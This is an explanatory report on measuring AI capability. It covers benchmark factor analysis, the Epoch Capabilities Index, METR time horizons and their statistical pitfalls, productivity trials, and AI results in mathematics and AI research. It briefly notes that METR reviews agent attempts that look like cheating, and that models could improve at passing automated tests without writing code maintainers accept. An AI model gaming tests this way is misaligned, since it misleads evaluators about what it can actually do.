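*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date in place of model size, because developers often don't publish the size of their leading models. The data came from a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. It covered 12 benchmarks and 421 usable configurations, counting one model at two levels of reasoning effort as two configurations. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

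Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, two tests of agents that use tools to serve customers, and a test of work in a computer's command line. Zhu wanted to know whether these four measure something the academic benchmarks don't.

Zhu first checked how many factors the data could support by measuring how much of the variation lay along each independent dimension and comparing the results with random data of the same size. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variation, for a total of 12. The first dimension had 9.53 units, far more than the 1.79 that chance could plausibly produce. The second had 0.91, below its chance level of 1.57. By this test there is one factor, and the economic benchmarks don't form a separate one.

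Zhu extracted three factors anyway to see how dominant the first was. It accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Other reasonable calculations put the figure between 90% and 95%, so the first factor appears dominant, but its exact share depends on the calculation. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.505).

Adjusting every score for release date reduced the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. If the factor were only a shared time trend, its share should have collapsed. The 95% interval for the change is wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the share fell by 24.1 points.

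A rough calculation also suggests that release date can't fully explain why the benchmarks correlate. If each benchmark tracked release date as closely as the first factor does, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, they would correlate about 0.5 with one another. Their actual average correlation is 0.79.

With three factors and the date adjustment, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor. Calling it an economic factor would be a mistake, because a general knowledge test that penalises made-up answers had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than the loadings of two of the economic benchmarks.

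### When two checks disagree

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, always testing the predictions on models he had left out of the fitting. One version of this check used only the average of the eleven scores, and another used three factors.

With linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs, three factors did better than the simple average. For the economic benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the differences between models, compared with 77% for the average. So the benchmarks contain some information that is lost in a single number, even though only one factor appeared in the first check.

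The results are compatible because the checks have different thresholds. With 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large before a researcher can distinguish it from chance, but even a small one can improve predictions slightly.

Three factors also gave better predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the improvement wasn't specific to economic work. Some of it may come from closely related tests. When Zhu hid one version of the command-line benchmark, a harder version remained among the predictors. He didn't run the stricter test of hiding all the economic benchmarks at once.

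The choice of method mattered too. Tree methods, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, did worse with three factors than with the average on all four economic benchmarks. They were also less accurate overall than the linear methods and had little data to learn from, so the linear result deserves more weight. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method in advance, and a four-point gain that depends on the method is weak evidence for several distinct abilities.

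### What could produce a general factor

A strong general factor has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Models differ in one real, general ability | Tests still correlate among models of similar size, age and training. Training on one kind of task also improves performance on unrelated kinds. |
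| Larger and newer models have had more training in many separate skills | Correlations shrink toward zero once researchers adjust fully for scale and training. Training on one kind of task mostly improves that kind. |
| The tests share a format | Correlations weaken when tests of different abilities also use different formats. A new format changes the ranking of models even if the subject stays the same. |

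Format probably contributes to the correlation, as BBQ suggests, but is unlikely to be the main cause. Zhu's benchmarks include exam-style questions, coding problems, banking tasks and side-by-side comparisons of professional work, and they still correlate strongly. One firm ran them all under the same harness, which may have strengthened the correlation.

Correlations shrank when Kearns adjusted for model size, but most of the agreement remained. The remaining agreement could be a sign of general ability, or it could reflect differences in training that the adjustment missed, since two models of equal size may have learned from very different amounts and kinds of data.

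An ability can be real even if it is correlated with scale. Among schoolchildren, both reading and arithmetic improve with age. Comparing only children of the same age would weaken the correlation between the two skills, but ten-year-olds really do read better than six-year-olds. Zhu similarly notes that the release-date trend he removed includes real progress. Evaluators should remove that trend when checking whether two tests measure different things, but keep it when measuring progress over time.

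Leaderboards can't distinguish general ability from many skills improving together, because developers change the size, data and training methods of their models at the same time. To better distinguish the two, researchers could take two copies of a model, train one further on chemistry problems, and test both on law, planning and unfamiliar games. Improvement in all of these areas would support a general ability, while improvement only at chemistry would strengthen the case for many separate skills.

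Even a real general factor would not be the same as general intelligence. Factors describe differences between models, so an ability that every model lacks can't appear in them. If every model on a leaderboard scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did in Hendrycks and colleagues' test, the memory test would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis. The remaining tests could still show a strong general factor.

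## Putting scores on a scale and extending the trend

Even a valid test produces only a percentage. To measure how far a system has come and how fast it is improving, evaluators need a scale on which they can compare results from different tests and on which equal steps mean equal gains.

### Why percentages can't be added or extended

A percentage score depends on the questions as much as on the system. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The average, about 50%, doesn't measure how much of mathematics Astra can do, because adding a third test that Astra found as easy as Tier 4 would raise it to 66%.

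Percentages also make poor trend lines. If a company's models score 20%, 50% and 80% in successive years, a straight line predicts 110% for the next. The ceiling distorts the trend well before scores reach 100%. Suppose a model starts one unit below the difficulty of the questions and gains one unit of ability a year. Under the item response formula, its scores will be 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The annual gain shrinks from 23 points to 7, so progress seems to slow even though ability rises by the same amount every year.

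### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's remedy is to join many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

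This puts models on the same scale even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models link them. Suppose two benchmarks both have an α of 1. On the first, an old model scores 27% and a newer one 73%, so the newer one is 2 units ahead. On the second, harder benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the latest one 73%, so the latest is another 2 units ahead. The latest model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the first benchmark. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can extend the scale by adding a harder one.

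The index has no natural unit or zero. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7, then 150 after Epoch changed the scale. So a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100.

The order of the models is more certain than the distances between them. On any one benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same gain as a rise from 50% to 73%, but this is an assumption. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The index also assumes that one number per model is enough, and the dominant first factor that Zhu found gives this some support.

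An ECI score doesn't show what kinds of task a model can do. Hernández-Orallo, Zhou and colleagues instead rate how much each task demands of separate abilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of a subject. They then estimate the level of demand a system can usually meet for each ability. This profile can help predict whether the system will manage a new task, once someone has rated that task. But the method depends on consistent ratings, and it gives each system several scores rather than the single score needed for a trend line.

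### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, rates tasks by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' relevant experience, attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For tasks without reliable times, it mostly uses an expert's estimate.
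2. The AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. People review any attempts that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success.

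If p is the chance that the system succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number a reflects how strong the system is, and b is how far the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = a/b and the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

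Suppose a hypothetical system has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and b = 0.6. Reliability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 8 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 97 minutes.

| Required reliability | Odds of success | Doublings below 8 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.31 | 97 minutes |
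| 95% | 19 to 1 | 4.91 | 16 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 7.66 | 2.4 minutes |

METR doesn't try to measure the 99% horizon. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's developers, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that doing so would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, which agrees with the 3/n rule. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If mistakes made 2% of them impossible, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would be zero.

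An 8-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the system doesn't have an even chance at every 8-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help less often than a 50% success rate suggests. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and an employee who already knew the code would probably be faster.

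Graphs of ECI scores and time horizons can look very different even when they describe the same progress. ECI scores have risen in a roughly straight line, while horizons measured in hours curve steeply upward. The horizon doubles each time ability rises by a fixed amount, so steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in hours.

The choice of units can also make the gain from one model release seem very large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Measured in hours, that gain was larger than all the progress before it, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with about six between GPT-4's 4-minute horizon and Opus 4.5's.

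### When equal multiples are not equal steps

In METR's formula, every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. To test this assumption, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose.

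A system that could just manage 3-minute tasks therefore needed relatively little improvement to manage 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours required much more, although both are tenfold increases and span the same height on METR's graph. Some of the rapid growth in the GPT-4 period therefore occurred because systems were in a range where a relatively small improvement produced a large increase in task length.

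Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's formula did, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch is not a reason to dismiss recent growth. But the longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and difficulty may rise more slowly or more steeply beyond that.

How long a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. METR found only a weak relation between the two on video understanding tasks. Kwa reports that horizons on computer tasks requiring vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, too short to pass Wozniak's test.

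### Errors in the human times

METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for each of those. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of 4.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, calculated how much these errors matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between different people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

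The doubling time is more robust because a constant error cancels out. If METR underestimates every human time by a factor of 2.3, it underestimates every horizon by the same factor, and the ratio between any two horizons stays the same.

An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out. Suppose horizons seem to rise from 4 minutes to 8 hours, about seven doublings. If the short times were right but the long tasks really took twice as long as METR estimated, there were eight doublings in the same period, so the doubling time is about an eighth shorter. METR may have made an error like this if it gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, who finish sooner than typical professionals would. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

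### What happens at the top of the scale

The method becomes unreliable when a system completes most of the longest tasks. The curve then reaches 50% near or beyond the longest task length tested, so the estimate of that point depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

If a system succeeds on 65% of 31 tasks that each take a person 16 hours, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so its true success rate could be from 48% to 82%. If b is 0.6, the corresponding horizons run from about 15 hours to more than 90.

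METR's actual intervals are similarly wide. Its 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end was nearly twice the length of the longest task. The two ends were 2.7 doublings apart, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In January, METR had already tried to extend the upper range of its test by increasing the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). A progress report from METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated by February.

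Near the ceiling, even very easy tasks can distort the result. Barry changed Opus 4.6's data to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. METR's formula assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the fitted curve. For a strong system, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures steepened the curve, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

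The choice of hard tasks also mattered. When Barry left out the tasks METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on those tasks. Barry thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgement. The new doubling time is about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise in a year. METR's January figure for the period since 2019 was 196 days, or less than a fourfold rise in a year.

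The longer tasks make it easier to distinguish the strongest systems again. Continued growth on a revised suite also makes it less likely that the earlier trend came from peculiarities of the old suite. But timing professionals on projects that last for weeks is expensive, so METR is most likely to need estimates for the long tasks.

### From a trend to a forecast

People use METR's graph to argue that AI capability has grown exponentially, that the growth will continue, and that it is leading to general intelligence. These claims need different kinds of evidence.

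The growth so far is well supported for self-contained software tasks. Horizons have risen from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error in any one model's horizon makes little difference. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line did. Kwa considers the slope of this long-run trend more important than the exact horizon of any particular model. The evidence for exponential growth is stronger than the evidence for a doubling time of 3.6 months, because the doubling time depends on the period and tasks chosen.

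The ECI also shows rapid recent progress, but its rates need more caution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This comparison makes sense only if one unit on the ECI represents the same gain near the top of the index as it does lower down.

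It is harder to establish whether the growth will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's results. The models fit the existing data about equally well but made very different predictions.

This can happen even when growth is heading for a limit. Suppose the true horizon follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1,000 hours. When exponential growth would have reached 40 hours, the S-shaped curve is at 38.5, and METR's intervals are far too wide to distinguish the two. Ten more doublings take three years at 3.6 months each. By then, the exponential curve has reached 40,960 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work, while the S-shaped curve is at 976 hours.

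METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, though there may still be one.

A forecast of continued growth therefore needs a reason to expect that growth to continue. Developers would have to keep increasing computing power and improving their training methods. Some of the recent acceleration may have come from using a larger share of computing power for reinforcement learning, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely. But AI's growing role in research could help sustain the growth. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR thinks this role probably caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic.

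Expecting the pace to fall back has recently led to forecasts that were too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with about a 20% chance that it would be above 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she expected the year-end horizon to exceed 100 hours. Her mistake is a reason to take fast growth seriously, but it doesn't show how long that growth can last.

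The inference from continued growth to general intelligence has the least support. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It may well be, but nobody has shown what time horizon an AI would need to reach to count as generally intelligent.

METR treats 167 hours as a month of work. A system starting at 16 hours would need 3.4 doublings to reach that level, which would take about a year if each doubling takes 3.6 months and nearly two years if each takes 196 days. Even then, the system would fail half of the month-long tasks in a software test.

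Kwa mentions a good argument that a true AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do anything a person can, however long it took. If so, horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because exponential growth never reaches infinity. Nobody knows when this will happen or how much faster the growth will be. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the one setting that controls this speed-up can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

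The meaning of a horizon also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. Cotra points out that one person usually has to debug a failing program from start to finish, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. If AI agents could split projects perfectly, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might be able to handle software projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. Kwa adds that in January the suite had no tasks in which the system talked to a person over several exchanges. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean three years of work with regular feedback from a manager or without any.

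Longer tasks may also require abilities that shorter ones don't, such as lasting memory. If so, horizons could keep doubling and then stall once tasks depend on weeks of accumulated experience, and results on tasks lasting a few hours would not have shown that a stall was coming.

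## Comparing test scores with results outside the test

People who use a model may not get more done when its time horizon doubles. To find out whether they do, researchers compare test scores with an outcome such as how fast programmers finish their work, which is a check of the test's criterion validity. Medical researchers have made similar comparisons for decades and have formal rules for deciding when a proxy can replace the outcome it stands for.

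### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A drug trial can take years if researchers have to wait to see which patients die. To save time, they may measure a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as blood pressure that they expect to change along with the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set a strict standard for surrogates: a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Statisticians usually break this standard into four criteria:

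1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the outcome.
3. The surrogate is correlated with the outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the fourth criterion is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Among patients with the same surrogate reading, those who took the drug must have the same risk of death as those who didn't.

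The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed what can happen when a surrogate meets the third criterion but not the fourth. After a heart attack, people with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. CAST's investigators first gave patients a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then assigned these patients at random to the drug or a placebo. The results after an average of ten months were:

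| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in every patient, yet patients who stayed on the drugs died more than twice as often as those who did not. Extra beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and they could cause dangerous rhythms of their own.

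An example with invented numbers shows why the correlation was misleading. Suppose 10% of patients with many extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients with few. A drug that suppresses the beats might seem likely to save 6 in every 100 patients who have many. But if heart damage causes both the beats and the deaths, and the drug doesn't repair the damage, 10% will still die. If the drug kills another 3%, the death rate rises to 13%, even though the surrogate measure, the number of extra beats, has improved.

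For AI, the surrogate is a benchmark score, the outcome might be how much work a company gets done, and the treatment is whatever developers changed to raise the score. A correlation between scores and usefulness across existing models meets only the third criterion. The fourth requires two models with the same score to be equally useful, regardless of how their developers achieved that score. Evaluators could test this by finding pairs of models with equal scores, where only one model in each pair was trained heavily on tasks like those in the benchmark, and comparing how well they do real work.

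### Whether AI makes programmers faster

A randomised trial can directly measure results outside the test. METR ran one in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, though the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The models they used were already doing well on programming benchmarks.

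Developers have since replaced those models. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. It estimates that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't show that AI helped. METR still thinks it probably did, because some programmers declined to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

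This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. Using AI for all ten would save 20% of the total time. If the programmer holds back the four tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, it will show no saving.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a similar pattern among the tasks that did enter the trial. It estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. If the tasks missing from the trial were even better suited to AI, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

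Programmers had also started running several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure of productivity. Suppose three tasks take an hour each without AI and 90 minutes each with it. The trial would record a 50% slowdown, even if the programmer ran all three at once and finished in 90 minutes instead of three hours.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the trial method as now unreliable and lists alternatives, including automatically analyzing records of agents' work. According to METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng tried this on 5,305 sessions from METR's own technical staff to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. Records like these can overstate the benefit, because people also ask agents to do things they would never have spent their own time on.

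### The same code judged twice

Another study kept the tasks the same and changed only how the solutions were judged. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which a model fixes a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the fix. METR asked maintainers of such projects to review passing fixes from recent AI agents, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

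A program can check whether the software now behaves correctly, but a maintainer also has to consider whether the next person will understand the code and whether it fits the rest of the project. However, the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the work. METR cautions that agents might also do better with feedback.

SWE-bench can still show whether models are improving, even though maintainers reject some of the fixes that pass its tests. If maintainers reject half of every model's passing fixes, a model with twice the score still produces twice as many acceptable fixes. The benchmark becomes misleading if newer models get better at passing the tests without getting better at writing code that maintainers want.

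METR also found this effect outside SWE-bench. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check.

### Two samples of paid work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both use human judges and real professional work, and both show AI getting better at paid work, but their results differ widely on how much of it AI can do. OpenAI reports that the best share of wins and ties on GDPval rose from 47.6% in the first results to 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The best success rate on the Remote Labor Index had reached only 16.1% by July 2026.

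Part of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval's seven-hour tasks usually required a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Projects in the Remote Labor Index averaged about 29 hours, and many required video, 3D models or architectural drawings. Models have been trained much more to produce text than to check whether a building looks right from every side.

The standards differ too. GDPval's judges choose the better of two pieces of work, so a model can win with a report that still needs corrections. The Remote Labor Index requires the whole project to be good enough for a reasonable client to accept in place of the professional's. Among the first failures, the Remote Labor Index found poor quality in about 46% of cases, incomplete work in about 36%, and damaged or unusable files in about 18%. Some projects had more than one fault.

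Errors also add up over the many steps of a project, so a model could do most individual office tasks well and still fail most large projects.

An employer deciding whether to use AI should therefore look at the test that most resembles the intended work. Neither test measures what happens after a company adopts a model, such as how much time staff spend correcting its output.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

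In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that a program can't easily mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers assessed. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The same update found very long time horizons on checkable tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. So a model could finish a week of programming but could not propose an evaluation that METR wanted to use.

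This failure matters for forecasts about AI research because somebody has to decide what to study before an agent can run the experiments. It is harder to say how far below human level the models were. People rarely have good ideas for evaluations either, so the comparison depends on how many human proposals the same researchers would have accepted. Two tasks also can't represent everything people mean by judgment.

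Models probably do poorly on open-ended work because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can score millions of attempts, as it can in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the poor results on open-ended work, but said a fuller understanding would need much more research.

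### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe how their own agents perform in everyday research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on such internal data with benchmark horizons at 80% reliability. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, Naam used a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

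OpenAI's published success rates make it possible to check the first of these. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons. The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each band on a doubling scale and fits the curve through the two points. The 50% horizon is 51 minutes in March and about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon is 13 minutes and 16 minutes.

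The October result is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so OpenAI's data support a very short internal horizon at 80% reliability. But two points are too few to fit a curve with confidence, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest band. In the same calculation, the 80% horizon barely moved, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much more slowly than METR's 3.6 months. Naam's claim that real-world progress is far slower than the benchmarks indicate therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

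Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work but people remain involved. These findings are consistent with a short horizon, but they can't confirm a ratio of 41.

The time horizons on the benchmark side of Naam's comparison are less direct than they appear, because they are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured by running each model on METR's tasks. As a rough check, if Astra's horizon of a working week means 40 hours at 50% reliability, and the slope is 0.6, its 80% horizon would be about 8 hours. That is 30 times the 16 minutes calculated from OpenAI's data, so the gap is probably large even without the conversion, although the slope is an assumption.

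Much of the gap could come from differences in how well people know the code they are working on. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI may base its estimates on a researcher who already knows the code. In its original time-horizon paper, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix a small set of problems in METR's own software. If the same were true of OpenAI's tasks, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

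Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to analyse data that turn out to be missing, or to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents' success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and 43.8% in October. The same calculation then gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes instead of 16.

Together, these two adjustments could explain most or all of the 33-fold gap, but both are guesses about OpenAI's tasks. A third objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of other companies, affects only the comparisons with the most capable models. It can't explain a gap between two estimates for the same model.

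The growth in OpenAI's own figures is also hard to interpret. The company changed its method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers handed over harder work as they came to trust the agents, but overstate it if they learned which jobs suit agents and assigned those.

OpenAI's descriptions of its progress can sound more impressive than these rates. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both can be true because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task with guidance may often fail a six-hour task alone.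 OpenAI expects overall research progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work because research has many other bottlenecks.

### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, AI's improvement outside the test was at least as impressive as its improvement in scores. If the rise from about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 reflected real mathematical ability, AI should also have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

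*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

The most famous result came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It is written in Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

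These results are strong evidence because there was no answer key for a model to memorise. Mathematicians also chose the problems long before anyone could use them to make an AI system look good. And AI didn't succeed only by finding counterexamples, which can be easier than finding a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

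The scores predicted the direction of the change better than its size. Nobody could have calculated from a score of 97.6% that the Riemann hypothesis would be among the problems solved. Astra solved only 3% of the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which suggested much more modest achievements. But that test limits spending and time on each problem, while a company can spend far more, use an unreleased model and have a mathematician guide the work. A low score under those limits is therefore poor evidence of what AI can't do with more resources.

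### The pace of research at Anthropic

AI research is a harder case because it combines checkable work with decisions about what to try. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

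The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

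Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models rule out that explanation, but outsiders can't test them.

This is weaker evidence for criterion validity than the mathematics results, because the index is built from benchmark scores. Faster growth in those scores can't show that they reflect anything outside the tests. METR saw other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

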